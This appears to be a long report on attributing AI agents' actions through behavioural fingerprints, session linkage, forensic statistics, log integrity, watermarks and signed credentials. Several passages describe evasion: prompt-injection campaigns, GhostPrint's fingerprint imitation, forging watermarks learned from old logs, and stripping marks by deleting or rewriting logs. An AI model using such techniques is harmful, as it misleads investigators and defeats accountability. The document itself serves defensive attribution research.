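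A popular harness probably has the same effect on agents, because its fixed steps fill every operator's log with the same actions. Maxion and Townsend also found that the easiest accounts to impersonate belonged to people with nearly average habits. With agents, the closest equivalent is an operator who keeps the default settings.

Changes in behaviour caused most of the false alarms. Four people accounted for 60% of them, and one of the four started using commands in patterns that were nothing like those in the enrolment data. Maxion and Townsend concluded that their detector still missed too many impostors and raised too many false alarms for practical use.

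They suggested that command names alone might not contain enough information. In *Masquerade Detection Using a Taxonomy-Based Multinomial Modeling Approach in UNIX Systems*, Ben Salem and Stolfo tried to model what users intended as well as the order of their commands. The original data remained in use for many years. For example, Parkhouse's 2018 thesis, *Masquerade Detection*, grouped its commands into topics.

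### Linking one attacker's sessions

Park and colleagues published the most direct test of linkage for agents in July 2026. They look for an outside attacker who plants instructions in an organisation's agents. A link means that two sessions had the same attacker, though the agents that carried out the instructions may belong to different deployments.

Their software makes three comparisons between each pair of sessions. The first covers tool use: which tools the agent called, in what order, which calls failed and what it did next. The second covers timing, including the gaps between calls and the length of the session. The third covers wording, using short strings of characters from the prompts. Each comparison gives a similarity, and the final score is

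*K* = 0.6 × tool use + 0 × timing + 0.4 × wording

The researchers chose these weights by trying different combinations on labelled data. Timing got a weight of zero because it didn't help.

The test data consisted of 2,000 artificial sessions, of which 70% were ordinary work, 15% were isolated attacks and 15% belonged to campaigns of several sessions. The researchers gave each invented attacker a type of attack, a writing style, preferred tools and a timing pattern, and language models produced the text. The AUROC in the next table shows how often a pair of sessions from the same campaign scored higher than a pair from different campaigns. Guessing would give 0.5.

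| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full score | 0.82 |
| Tool use only | 0.78 |
| Wording only | 0.71 |
| Timing only | 0.56 |
| Full score, attackers using the same type of attack | 0.60 |
| Full score, writing styles crossed | 0.60 |
| Tool use only, writing styles crossed | 0.69 |
| Wording only, writing styles crossed | 0.27 |

In the tests with crossed styles, each attacker wrote in two styles and several attackers shared each style. The software had to rank a pair of sessions by the same attacker in different styles above a pair by different attackers in the same style. Comparing wording did worse than guessing because it linked sessions that shared a style. Much of the main result evidently came from the writing styles and attack types that the researchers had assigned, although comparing tool use still helped in these tests.

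The software did much worse when it had to find campaigns among ordinary sessions. Of almost two million possible pairs, 1,728 were correct links. Only two of the 20 highest-scoring pairs were correct, and only five of the top 100. Pairs in the top 20 were still more than 100 times as likely to be correct as pairs picked at random. Park and colleagues recommend filtering the sessions first and using the score only to suggest links for a person to check.

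The score was less sensitive to disguise and missing data. When attackers changed their tool use, timing and wording all at once, without seeing the scores, the AUROC fell only from 0.816 to 0.807. It fell to 0.76 when the researchers deleted half of the tool calls. In small tests with real harnesses, the AUROC was 0.70 for OpenClaw and 0.66 for LangGraph, though the researchers had scripted those attacks as well.

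### Noticing that someone else has taken over

A simulation from November 2026 is closer to the UNIX experiment. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) simulated twelve principals, the people an agent works for. All the sessions came from recorded runs of one model, GPT-4o, on 40 office tasks, so differences between models could not reveal which principal was in charge.

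Shavit divided the tasks into four groups: email, calendar, files and everything else. Each principal got a random mixture of the four groups and a personal timing scale. One principal might mostly send email, while another might divide the work between calendars and files. Each session was a sequence of 20 to 30 tasks, with about 51 tool calls in total.

In the takeover test, a different principal's tasks began between 30% and 70% of the way through a session. The detector measured how often each tool appeared in the latest 20 calls, how much the arguments varied and how long the gaps between calls were. It calculated the Mahalanobis distance between these measurements and the original principal's usual behaviour, which it had learned from 24 earlier sessions. A second version learned what was usual from the current session alone.

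| Change during the session | Calls flagged, using earlier sessions | Calls flagged, using the current session |
|---|---|---|
| Another principal takes over | 24.2% | 11.9% |
| The tasks change gradually | 12.8% | 14.9% |
| An outsider's instructions hijack one or two tasks | 7.2% | 11.4% |

These rates apply at a threshold that also flags 5% of ordinary calls, so flagging calls at random would catch 5% in every case. At best, the detector caught about a quarter of the calls made after a takeover, about five times the rate expected by chance. In shorter sessions of about 20 calls, the version that used only the current session was close to guessing because it needed 20 calls before it could start.

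Shavit also tried checking each call against a plan drawn up from the user's request. This check caught 76% of the hijacked calls but did no better than chance at detecting a takeover, because the new principal's requests produce a new plan, which the agent's calls then fit. A security system can therefore be good at detecting forbidden actions without being able to identify who is giving the orders.

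The modest rates are probably optimistic for real operators. Shavit created the differences between principals by assigning their tasks and timing, and the person who took over was always the one whose mixture of tasks differed most. The sessions also drew on only 40 recorded runs, so the same runs must have appeared repeatedly in training and testing. Real agents would vary more. Park and colleagues' attackers were artificial in the same way. Of the three experiments, only the UNIX study used differences that already existed between people.

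### What would a fair test need?

A fair test has to compare pairs of sessions from the same operator with pairs from different operators who run the same model and harness, with the same time between sessions in both groups. The operators should be independent and write their own instructions, and their tasks should overlap so that the type of work alone doesn't identify an operator. Twenty operators with ten sessions each, recorded weeks apart, would provide 900 pairs from the same operator and 19,000 from different ones.

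To keep the software from linking sessions by their servers, the researchers could put all operators on the same servers in one version of the test and let some operators change servers in another. They would also need evidence other than style to establish who ran each session. Park and colleagues suggest using the findings of real investigations or hiring testers to play the attackers.

Wilson and colleagues' experiment meets some of these conditions. Nine of their agents ran the same model in the same harness on the same site, and each produced hundreds of sessions, which is more than enough to compare. But one research team wrote all the instructions, the experiment lasted only a week, and the researchers compared averages without trying to link sessions.

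Moltbook also has thousands of agents from independent operators. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier could tell individual agents there apart by their writing more easily than individual users of Reddit, which Moltbook imitates. They attribute this to a few very prolific agents with unusual styles. The data covered only two weeks and did not include the agents' models or prompts, so the classifier may have been detecting an agent's model or prompt.

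*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for Moltbook accounts that might share an operator. It searched for identical posts, matching hours of activity, similar names and accounts that replied to themselves, and flagged 3,734 of 27,270 agents for at least one of these. One pair of accounts was active in 61 of the same 64 ten-minute periods. Another search found 141 accounts with numbered versions of the same name.

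Nobody has confirmed who ran these accounts, so the study's error rate is unknown. The signs also vary in strength. A long series of numbered account names is hard to explain without a common operator, but the 136 accounts that posted an identical command for creating a digital token could belong to strangers who copied it from one another. An account replying to itself isn't evidence of a link to any other account.

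Ownership records could help check such links. *MoltGraph* (2026) connects Moltbook agents to their owners' X accounts, but one account had 2,328 agents and the next largest had four, so the records contain few independent owners with many agents. Linking sessions of the same agent would be easier to test, and *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) lists the stability of an account's style as a topic for future work.

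Companies' own logs may not be suitable either. Shavit had access to some, but they covered a single service and the users shared network addresses, so the logs varied too little for a test.

### Several sources in one log

All these methods assume that a session has one source, but many harnesses let an agent start sub-agents to do parts of a job, and these may run different models. A harness can also change models mid-session, perhaps to use a cheaper one for routine steps. One log may then record the behaviour of several models, as the log of the Hugging Face intrusion presumably did.

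Suppose a harness divides its steps equally between agents A and B from the earlier example. A spends 60% of its steps reading and B spends 40%, so the combined log shows 50%, which matches neither agent but could match an unrelated third one. If A takes 80% of the steps the following week, the combined share rises to 56%, and the deployment's behaviour seems to have changed even though neither agent's has.

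The order of actions in the log also changes when agents work at the same time. If agent A reads three files while agent B runs two tests, the log may alternate between reading and testing, a pattern that neither agent follows. The UNIX data had the same defect, because the system recorded commands as they finished and mixed commands from different windows. Maxion and Townsend thought this might have harmed the methods that relied on order.

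The operator can avoid this problem by keeping good records. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a log that records an identifier for each session, the name of the agent that took each step and the name of the model used in each call. An investigator with this log could separate the records by agent and model before comparing them. By contrast, the five cooperating agents described in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) each write their own log, so an investigator has to join several logs to follow a single request. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that no common format covers tool calls, memory and messages between agents.

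A victim sees only the combined requests. Separate network connections or login credentials might show which requests belong together, but sub-agents can share both. The victim could look for a sudden change in behaviour, as Shavit's detector did, but a single agent's behaviour can also change suddenly. For example, when an OpenClaw session grows too long for the model, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Wilson and colleagues warn that this may change the agent's behaviour.

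If the file company suspects that several agents took part, it could divide each Monday's log into stretches and compare every stretch from one night with every stretch from the other. This might reveal an agent that took part on both nights even if the complete logs look different. But ten stretches from each night make 100 comparisons, and each could produce a false match.

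## How strong is a behavioural match as evidence?

A behavioural match can narrow the list of possible sources, but it is rarely enough on its own to identify one. Its strength depends on how many other sources there are and how often they would also match. A classifier that was right 95% of the time in testing can still be wrong about most of the matches it reports in real use, because the mix of sources is different.

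Publishing a match percentage on its own can do serious harm. In November 2025, Blaze News reported that a former police officer's walk was a 94% match for the walk of the person who planted pipe bombs in Washington in January 2021. She has sued, and says the story led to an FBI investigation and that her employer put her on leave, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ex-Capitol Police officer sues Blaze over suggestion she planted Jan. 6 pipe bomb* (2026). Blaze, which is contesting the lawsuit, retracted the story after the FBI arrested somebody else. In August 2026, prosecutors told a court that the FBI had found "zero evidence" connecting her with the bombs, according to Raw Story's *MAGA official suffers humiliation as DOJ obliterates high-profile pipe bomb case* (2026).

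A figure like 94% could be a similarity score on the software's own scale or the software's accuracy in earlier tests. Neither is the probability that the match is right. Suppose gait software accepts 94% of true matches and wrongly accepts 6% of other people. If 100,000 people could have been in the city that night, about 6,000 innocent people would match.

### Counting right and wrong matches

A similar calculation is possible with real error rates from LIDAR, the method for recognising the model behind a coding agent. Wang and colleagues found that, in the OpenCode harness, LIDAR accepted and correctly named 75.83% of samples from enrolled models and wrongly accepted 15% of samples from unfamiliar ones. Their balanced accuracy of 80.42% is the average of 75.83% and the 85% of unfamiliar samples that LIDAR rejected. It gives enrolled and unfamiliar models equal weight, but an investigator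 may meet far more of one than the other. The table shows how LIDAR would handle 100 samples for different mixes of the two.

| Samples from unfamiliar models | Enrolled and correctly named | Unfamiliar but accepted | Share of these matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.2 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 50 | 37.9 | 7.5 | 83% |
| 90 | 7.6 | 13.5 | 36% |
| 99 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 5% |

LIDAR's error rates are the same in every row. When 50 of 100 samples come from unfamiliar models, it correctly names the model for about 38 samples and makes about 7.5 false matches. When 90 do, it correctly names about 7.6 and makes about 13.5 false matches, so most of its matches are wrong.

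The table overstates how often LIDAR's matches are right, because it leaves out samples from enrolled models that LIDAR accepted under the wrong name. Wang and colleagues don't separate these from the enrolled samples that LIDAR rejected. If LIDAR gave a wrong name to all of the remaining 24% of enrolled samples, the share of right matches would fall from 83% to 66% in the second row and from 36% to 32% in the third.

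The 15% is also uncertain. It appears to be 9 of 60 samples, with 15 samples from each of four unfamiliar models. The errors may be spread across all four models, or LIDAR may have misidentified one model 60% of the time and the others never.

### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Statisticians keep the mixture of sources separate from the strength of the evidence. The prior odds are the odds that a suspicion is right before anyone considers the match. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the match is if the suspicion is right than if it is wrong. Multiplying them gives the odds after the match:

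odds after the match = prior odds × likelihood ratio

LIDAR's likelihood ratio on OpenCode is 75.83/15, or about 5. If 90% of samples come from unfamiliar models, the prior odds that a sample comes from an enrolled one are 10 to 90. A match multiplies these odds by that ratio, raising them to about 51 to 90, which is equivalent to the 36% probability in the table.

The 15% is the probability that LIDAR accepts a sample from an unfamiliar model. It is easily confused with the probability that an accepted sample came from an unfamiliar model, which is 64% in this example.

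A stricter detector makes each match stronger evidence but finds fewer matches. At the setting that reduced wrong acceptances to 2.5% and correct ones to 59%, the likelihood ratio is about 23. Even if 90% of samples came from unfamiliar models, about 72% of matches would be right, but LIDAR would miss about two-fifths of the samples from enrolled models.

Even a large likelihood ratio may not be enough to establish a link when true links are rare. In Park and colleagues' search for attack campaigns, the 20 highest-scoring pairs had a likelihood ratio of about 130, but 18 of them were false matches because only about one pair in 1,157 was a true link.

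The prior odds have to come from other evidence, such as a list of accounts that were active on both nights. An analyst who has studied only the logs can report the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the investigator or court that sees the whole case.

### Searching through many candidates

False matches multiply when software compares a session with many candidates. If each comparison has a probability *f* of a false match, the probability that *N* independent comparisons all avoid one is (1 − *f*)ᴺ. The probability of at least one false match is therefore

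1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

| False match rate per comparison | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If the file company makes 100 comparisons between stretches of its two logs, a false match rate of 1% gives it a 63% chance of at least one false match. To keep that chance below 5%, the company would need a rate of about 0.05%. These figures assume the comparisons are independent, but stretches from one night resemble each other. False matches would therefore tend to come in groups, and the security staff might take them as confirming one another.

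Such strict thresholds also reject many genuine matches, as the keystroke competition showed.

A behavioural match is stronger evidence when other evidence already pointed to that system than when the match came from searching 1,000 candidates, because the prior odds are higher. An analyst should therefore report the number of candidates searched along with the best score.

### Other deployments of the same model

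The formula above covers sources that match by chance. A stricter threshold won't remove deployments that match because they run the same model. Suppose 100,000 deployments could have carried out the intrusion, and 5,000 of them run the same model in the same harness. A fingerprint that identified this combination perfectly would rule out 95,000 deployments and leave 5,000 that fit equally well. The probability that each of these was responsible would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000.

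The likelihood ratio here is 20, which is 1 divided by the combination's 5% share of all deployments. Recognising the model more accurately could not raise it. A match with a combination that only 0.1% of deployments use would have a likelihood ratio of 1,000, so matching a rare combination is much stronger evidence than matching a common one.

The share has to be measured among agents that break into companies. If the same combination accounts for 60% of those agents, perhaps because its model is free and seldom refuses requests, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to about 1.7. An investigator would struggle to estimate this share, since intruders don't disclose which systems they use.

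The analyst also has to state the alternative explanation. The file company's two logs might be 100 times as likely if one deployment produced both as if two different models did. But if the alternative is two operators who run the same model in the same harness with similar instructions, the ratio could be close to 1. A report that gave only the first ratio would be accurate but could easily lead the company to accuse the wrong operator.

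### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

Most software produces a score that someone has to interpret. Wang and colleagues note that LIDAR's scores express relative likelihoods and are not calibrated probabilities of identity. If probabilities are calibrated, about 90% of the matches rated at 90% are right. A classifier can put the right candidate first nearly every time and still be badly calibrated, because the right candidate only needs the highest score to come first.

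To calibrate a linkage score, an analyst collects pairs of sessions with known sources and counts how often each range of scores occurs. Suppose a score between 0.8 and 0.9 occurs in 20% of pairs from the same deployment and 0.5% of pairs from different deployments. A new pair with a score in that range has a likelihood ratio of 40. But if most of the pairs from different deployments also involved different models, 40 would be far too high for a case where the sessions might come from two operators using the same model.

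The amount of data limits how large a likelihood ratio the analyst can defend. If none of 300 independent pairs of sessions from different deployments reaches a certain score, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. The ratio could then be as low as 100, even if every pair from the same deployment reaches that score. Real data may support even less, because the pairs may not be independent. One session from each of 25 deployments makes 300 pairs, but each session appears in 24 of them.

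### Why repeated matches add less than they seem to

Likelihood ratios from separate sessions can be multiplied only if the sessions are independent once the source is known. Three LIDAR matches with a ratio of 5 each would then give 5 × 5 × 5, or 125. But suppose LIDAR mistakes the same 15% of unfamiliar models for enrolled ones every time and never mistakes the rest. An unfamiliar model that matched once would match every time, so the second and third matches would add no evidence that the source is an enrolled model. LIDAR probably falls somewhere between these two cases, and four unfamiliar models are too few to show where.

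A safer method is to treat all the sessions from one source as a single piece of evidence. The analyst measures how often a whole set of sessions from an unfamiliar deployment passes the test, and uses that rate in the likelihood ratio. This requires data from many deployments, which more sessions from the same few deployments can't replace.

Different features of one session may not be independent evidence. An agent's quick retries and its choice of tools might both come from its harness, so multiplying their separate likelihood ratios could count the harness's influence twice.

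### What courts have made of gait evidence

Courts have already had to assess experts who compare how people walk in two videos. British judges received a guide to this method, *Forensic gait analysis* (Cubie, Theologis and colleagues, 2017). According to the Royal Society's *Courtroom science primers launched today* (2017), the guide advises that the scientific evidence supporting gait analysis is "extremely limited". The Law Gazette reported that the guide nevertheless predicted courts would see more of it as security cameras spread.

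Freckelton's *Guarding the Gait* reviews the main rulings. In each case, the prosecution wanted an expert to compare the accused with a figure on security video.

| Case | Expert's estimate of how common the features were | What the court allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Aitken, Canada | At most 1% of the population | The comparison, without the estimate |
| Otway, England | About 7% of the expert's patients, for one feature | The comparison, without a probability that it was right |
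| Hashi, England | Under 5% for one feature, under 10% for another | The comparison and the estimates |
| Crupi, Australia | None | Nothing |

The experts based their estimates on their own experience with patients, and the expert in Hashi said that no database existed. He also said that having both an inward-turning left foot and knock knees was more significant than having either alone, because the two features were unconnected. If he was right, multiplying the two limits would put the combination at under 0.5% of people, but the figure could be close to 5% if nearly everyone with the inward-turning foot also has knock knees.

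The English appeal judges relied partly on jurors being able to see the features themselves. Jurors can look for an inward-turning foot on a screen, but they can't check by eye a distance calculated from 272 features. An expert on agents could show them some of the habits behind a match, such as a test after every edit, but LIDAR's evidence is spread over too many features to show them all. Freckelton is not convinced that the safeguard was enough even for gait. Jurors in Aitken had no statistics for judging how significant the similarities were, and might have given them too much weight.

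The judge in Crupi took a stricter view in 2020. A professor of biomechanical engineering had measured step length, step frequency and walking speed in 95 video clips, and called the average step lengths in two groups of clips "remarkably similar". But he didn't know how common those measurements were in the population, had never compared people on security video, and didn't discuss differences between the walks. He had also calculated speeds from the cameras' time stamps, which he hadn't checked. The judge accepted that the measurement faults might have made little difference, but there was no way of knowing. The judge considered that the evidence, even at its strongest, showed similarity and not identity.

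The Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of Practice for Forensic Gait Analysis* (2020), written for England and Wales, states that gait features "cannot currently be used to identify a person from an open population". Experts could still give an opinion on whether figures in several clips appeared to be linked, which is close to what the file company wants to know about its two Mondays.

The code requires experts to define what a method must do and what results would be acceptable, then test it and have someone independent assess the work. The method must be validated again after a change that could affect the results. A new version of an agent's model or harness would presumably count as such a change.

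Other rules aim to reduce bias. The expert studies the video of the unknown person before seeing the suspect and receives only the relevant facts of the case. Another expert reviews the work. An analyst of agent logs could likewise list the intruder's unusual habits before opening any of the suspect's sessions.

The expert then uses a published scale of verbal expressions to report how strongly the findings support one of two opposing propositions. The code allows an expert to give a numerical likelihood ratio only if the expert is competent, has calculated the ratio and discloses the data. If the expert uses a database, a court may question its admissibility unless both sides can use it and the size of its population and how well that population suits the case are stated. An expert who doesn't use a database has to make clear in the report that the strength of the evidence is a matter of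 opinion. The *Critical review of the use and scientific basis of forensic gait analysis* (2018) had also called for standard databases, proficiency tests for analysts, and guidelines on when courts should admit gait evidence.

The code also quotes a warning from the Privy Council, a senior appeal court, that a technique good enough for a medical diagnosis may not be good enough for a criminal trial. Using agent fingerprints as criminal evidence would be a similar change of purpose. If LIDAR wrongly contradicts a service's claim about its model, a customer might lose some time and switch suppliers. The same error rate would be much harder to accept in a criminal case.

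### Can the log be trusted?

Agent logs can have the same problem as the unchecked time stamps in Crupi. On the first Monday, the file company's intruder seemed to try a second route to the invoices before it searched the help pages. Suppose the help pages run on a separate server whose clock is nine seconds fast. The search logged at 02:14:21 then happened at 02:14:12, one second before the second attempt, and the habit the analyst noticed never existed. Anyone who relies on the order or timing of actions needs records of how far each server's clock was from a common standard.

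A log also has to be complete, or at least show where events are missing. Servers can drop events when they are busy, and companies delete old records to save space. A browser crash could erase events that a script like Kang and colleagues' had not yet sent. If the missing event is a test after the last edit, the agent will appear not to have tested its final changes. Numbering events as they occur makes gaps visible. The analyst also needs to know which events the system was set up to record, because an action it never records will be missing from every session.

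Systems usually protect logs against later changes with hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and it changes unpredictably when the data changes. The system calculates each log entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash. Changing the third entry therefore changes its hash and every later one, so the altered log no longer matches the original hashes.

Someone who controls the whole log could change it and then recalculate all the hashes. The company can prevent this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party, who keeps it with the date. The hashes still can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. LIDAR's threat model assumes that the attacker can't alter the software that records the agent's actions. The file company can't assume this if its intruder gained control of a server, but it can limit the damage by immediately copying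 each entry to a separate machine.

The chain of custody records who has held the evidence and what they have done to it. The gait code calls for a direct copy of the original video, preferably in its original format, and a record of every conversion, enhancement and software version. The equivalent for an agent's logs, including those from the reference sessions, is to keep the raw records and document how the software translated them into a common set of actions.

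Even a complete and unaltered log may record an intruder deliberately copying another agent's habits. Wang and colleagues didn't test LIDAR against such imitation, so its 15% false acceptance rate applies only to models that weren't trying to pass for another. If someone had a reason to frame the suspect, the analyst has to include imitation among the alternative explanations, which lowers the likelihood ratio by an amount nobody has yet measured for LIDAR.

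## Do secret marks and signed credentials identify agents better?

Secret marks and signed credentials can distinguish deployments that behave identically, which a fingerprint can't do. But someone has to set them up before the agent acts, and an intruder has little reason to. A fingerprint needs no setup, though anyone who can observe an agent's habits can try to imitate them. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes GhostPrint, an attack in which a provider trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. Marks and credentials rely on a secret key, which an agent can use without revealing it.

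### How a behavioural watermark works

A behavioural watermark is a secret bias in an agent's choices. Suppose a developer sells an agent that files invoices. At many steps the agent has two equally good options, such as listing a folder or searching it by name. Its software uses a secret key and the current situation to label one option "favoured", and the agent picks that option slightly more often than it otherwise would. The labels look random, and a different key would often favour the other option. In a dispute, the developer uses the key to recompute the label for every choice in the log and counts how many were favoured.

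Suppose the log contains 100 such choices and the agent took the favoured option in 65 of them. An agent without the key would take it about 50 times, because the labels are unrelated to its habits. Its chance of taking it 65 or more times is about 0.18%, or 1 in 570. A short log is much less convincing, because 13 out of 20 is the same proportion but has a 13% chance of happening by luck. If an investigator tried the keys of 1,000 unrelated developers on the longer log, there would be an 83% chance that at least one key matched 65 or more choices.

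Unlike a fingerprint's false match rate, these chances don't depend on how other agents behave. Two strangers who run the same model in the same harness leave different marks if they have different keys.

However, pushing an agent towards one option can make it worse at its job. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple biased watermark on ALFWorld, a set of simulated, text-based household tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 89.5% to 78.8%, and it needed about a third more steps.

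### Marking choices without bias

AgentMark doesn't change how likely the agent is to take each action. The software gets the probability of each possible action from the model, then uses the key instead of the usual random draw to choose one. If two actions are equally likely, for example, the software would normally toss a coin. AgentMark instead calculates a secret bit from the key and the situation, combines it with one bit of a hidden message, and uses the result to choose the action. The choices look like fair coin tosses to an outsider, but the owner can read the message.

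The message carries an identification number. Each hidden bit gives the owner an equation about that number's binary digits, such as that the first and third add up to an odd total. The owner can recover the number from any large enough set of equations, so it doesn't matter which steps are missing from the log. Ten more equations than the number has binary digits are enough to determine it at least 99.9% of the time. The marked agent succeeded at 89.3% of the household tasks, compared with 89.5% without the mark.

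AgentMark is much less reliable when somebody has reworded the log. The secret bits depend on what the agent saw at each step, and the owner needs that text to recalculate them. When Huang and colleagues reworded that text without changing its meaning, only 17% of the marked steps gave the same bits as before.

*TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a reseller who controls the log and passes off a developer's agent as its own. (This watermark is unrelated to Trace, the method Pasquini and colleagues used to identify hacking agents.) The reseller might delete steps, which defeats a key that depends on each step's position, or rename actions, which defeats a key that depends on each step's content. TRACE therefore uses two marks.

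The first mark affects which action the agent takes, using a key that depends on its previous action. Every possible action gets a secret number *r* between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

*r*^(1/*p*)

where *p* is the action's probability. Suppose that opening a folder has a probability of 0.8 and a secret number of 0.5, while searching has a probability of 0.2 and a secret number of 0.9. The values are 0.42 and 0.59, so the agent searches. Over many different secret numbers, it would still open the folder 80% of the time.

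However, the chosen actions tend to have high secret numbers, so the detector adds up −ln(1 − *r*) across the choices. The average is 1 per choice in a log made without the key, while the search in the example contributes 2.3. When only one action is possible, the agent takes it whatever the secret number is, so the step carries no mark.

The second mark affects how many log entries each decision leaves. The key and the decision's position determine whether the software adds a redundant entry. Renaming actions can't change the number of entries.

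Gao and colleagues measured how far each mark stood out from chance, in standard deviations, and required at least 2 for detection. On ToolBench, a set of tasks that involve choosing online tools, deleting 70% of the recorded results reduced the first mark from 11.3 to 4.1. Rewriting actions erased the first mark but left the second at 14.3, however many actions were rewritten. In the combinations they tested, both marks became undetectable only when the reseller deleted 70% of the results and rewrote at least 60% of the actions, or deleted 50% and rewrote 80%. The researchers argue that this much editing would ruin the product. Their argument seems most convincing when customers check the log, because customers who want only the finished work may never read it.

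TRACE had no clear effect on success at the household tasks, which was 83.6% with the marks and 82.4% without. It added about 11 entries to each log. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first mark identified 87% to 94% of single household sessions. ToolBench sessions were too short to identify individually because they averaged 1.4 usable choices, but combining ten of them let the second mark identify the agent every time.

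### Forged marks and edited logs

A reseller tries to remove a mark, but someone who wants to frame the owner would try to forge one. Many marking schemes favour the same action every time a given situation occurs, so an observer who sees enough logs can learn these preferences without the key and write a false log that follows them.

Rahaman, Gao and colleagues tested this attack in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026). Their simulated forger studied 200 marked logs and rewrote 50 unmarked ones. When the key depended on the step number and recent actions, roughly as in AgentMark, 17 of the 50 forgeries passed a check for the owner's mark. They used a simplified version of AgentMark, so the figure doesn't measure how easily someone could forge AgentMark's own marks.

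The researchers' scheme, AgentAnchor, also includes a new session identifier in the calculation, so preferences learned from earlier sessions don't apply to the next one. With this scheme, one of 50 forgeries passed, and the software attributed none of them to the owner when it had to choose among 256 possible owners. The protection depends on never using an identifier twice. When the forger had seen logs with the same identifiers, 44 of the 50 forgeries passed.

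To check a log, AgentAnchor compares the owner's key with 1,999 random ones and reports a mark only if at most one of them fits the log as well as the owner's does. It detected the mark in 47 of 50 household sessions and 17 of 30 shopping sessions, and it never found one in an unmarked session. When sessions were grouped in fives, it identified the owner of every group. Deleting 30% of the steps reduced the number of household groups identified to 8 of 10, and removing the session identifiers made identification impossible.

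AgentAnchor changes the probabilities of the agent's actions substantially. It multiplies the probability of each favoured action by *e*^λ and that of every other action by *e*^−λ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It chooses λ to keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original probabilities within 0.4 nats (about 0.58 bits). This limit allows an even split between favoured and other actions to become about 91% to 9%. Rahaman and colleagues don't claim that the agent remains as good at its tasks.

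*TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks coding agents by changing how they read files. A key selects about 30% of file names, and for those files the software switches between two similar read-only actions. The pattern encodes a six-bit number identifying the deployment, so one key can distinguish 64 deployments even if they all run the same model in the same harness. Zeng and colleagues recovered the right number from all 27 batches of 50 sessions they tested. When they randomly deleted, inserted or replaced a number of actions equal to half of each log, they still recovered it at least 76% of the time in every test.

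TrajMark also inserts extra read-only actions that act as seals. The key and the preceding steps determine each seal's action type, so editing one of those steps usually causes a mismatch, though a seal has about a 1 in 12 chance of still matching by chance. TrajMark detected between 95.5% and 100% of single edits, depending on the agent and model. For 95.8% of random single edits, it also identified a stretch of the log, typically 15 actions long, that contained the change. In one harness, the seals added about seven actions to each session, or 22%.

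| Scheme | Main threat it addresses | Detection result | Task success with the mark | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentMark | Lost steps | Under 1% false positives with at least eight spare equations | 89.3% | 89.5% |
| TRACE | Deleted or rewritten records | 87–94% of single household sessions | 83.6% | 82.4% |
| AgentAnchor | Forgery learned from old logs | 47 of 50 household sessions | No claim | No claim |
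| TrajMark | Edited coding logs | 27 of 27 batches | 26.9% | 26.3% |

The success rates for AgentMark and TRACE come from household tasks, and TrajMark's come from software repairs. Only the difference between the last two columns shows how much a mark affects success.

None of these schemes could read a mark from the file company's log as it stands. AgentMark and AgentAnchor need the probability of every action the agent considered, and TRACE needs a list of the actions available at each step. TrajMark works from visible actions alone, but it was designed for coding agents. Marks can also go into an agent's writing. In *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), each agent in a team has its own key.

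The owner also has to share the secret key with anyone who checks the mark. Zeng and colleagues and Rahaman and colleagues both acknowledge that anyone who holds the key can forge a valid mark. A match may therefore satisfy the owner without proving anything to a court that doesn't trust the owner. Partly for this reason, Zeng and colleagues prefer signed logs wherever a trusted logger can produce them and the signatures survive.

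### What does a signature prove?

A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps the private key and publishes the other, so anyone can check a signature but only the holder of the private key can make one. A credential is a signed statement that connects a public key to a name. In *InterSAGE* (2026), for example, a central registry signs three things together:

credential = Sign(agent's identifier, agent's public key, maximum permissions)

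The identifier is based on the agent's developer, its code and where it is deployed. To use the credential, the agent signs a new random message from the service it wants to enter. If this signature and the registry's signature on the credential are both valid, the registry has vouched for the key, and whoever replied has access to the matching private key. The signatures don't show which model chose the agent's actions.

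Some of the necessary standards already exist. SPIFFE is an open standard that gives programs short-lived credentials, with names such as spiffe://example.com/agents/invoices. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) explains how its main implementation, SPIRE, issues them. A central server checks the identity of the machine, perhaps using a document from the cloud company or a security chip. A helper program on that machine then uses the operating system to identify the process requesting a credential, and the server signs one for it. The credential identifies a process on a machine, and a separate system must determine what that process may do.

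The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a proposal called AIMS for identifying agents. It combines SPIFFE names, OAuth (a widely used system for granting access) and signed tokens that carry the agent's identity beyond a single network connection. The payments company Block already uses this combination, according to Otsuka and colleagues. In March 2026, *AIP* (2026) noted that the authorisation section of the AIMS draft still read "TODO Security". By November, *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cited AIMS as an unfinished draft of an IETF working group.

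*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the specification for using SPIFFE credentials to log in to OAuth servers is also still a draft. MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, identifies an agent's software by a web address that the software controls.

Other proposals try to connect the agent to a person or company. *AIP* describes an IETF draft for a credential that identifies the agent and its owner, but the draft doesn't cover chains in which one agent passes work to another. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) lists two more drafts, for a naming service like the internet's address book and a registry that relies on tamper-resistant hardware. The US standards agency NIST started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, according to *Before the Tool Call* (2026).

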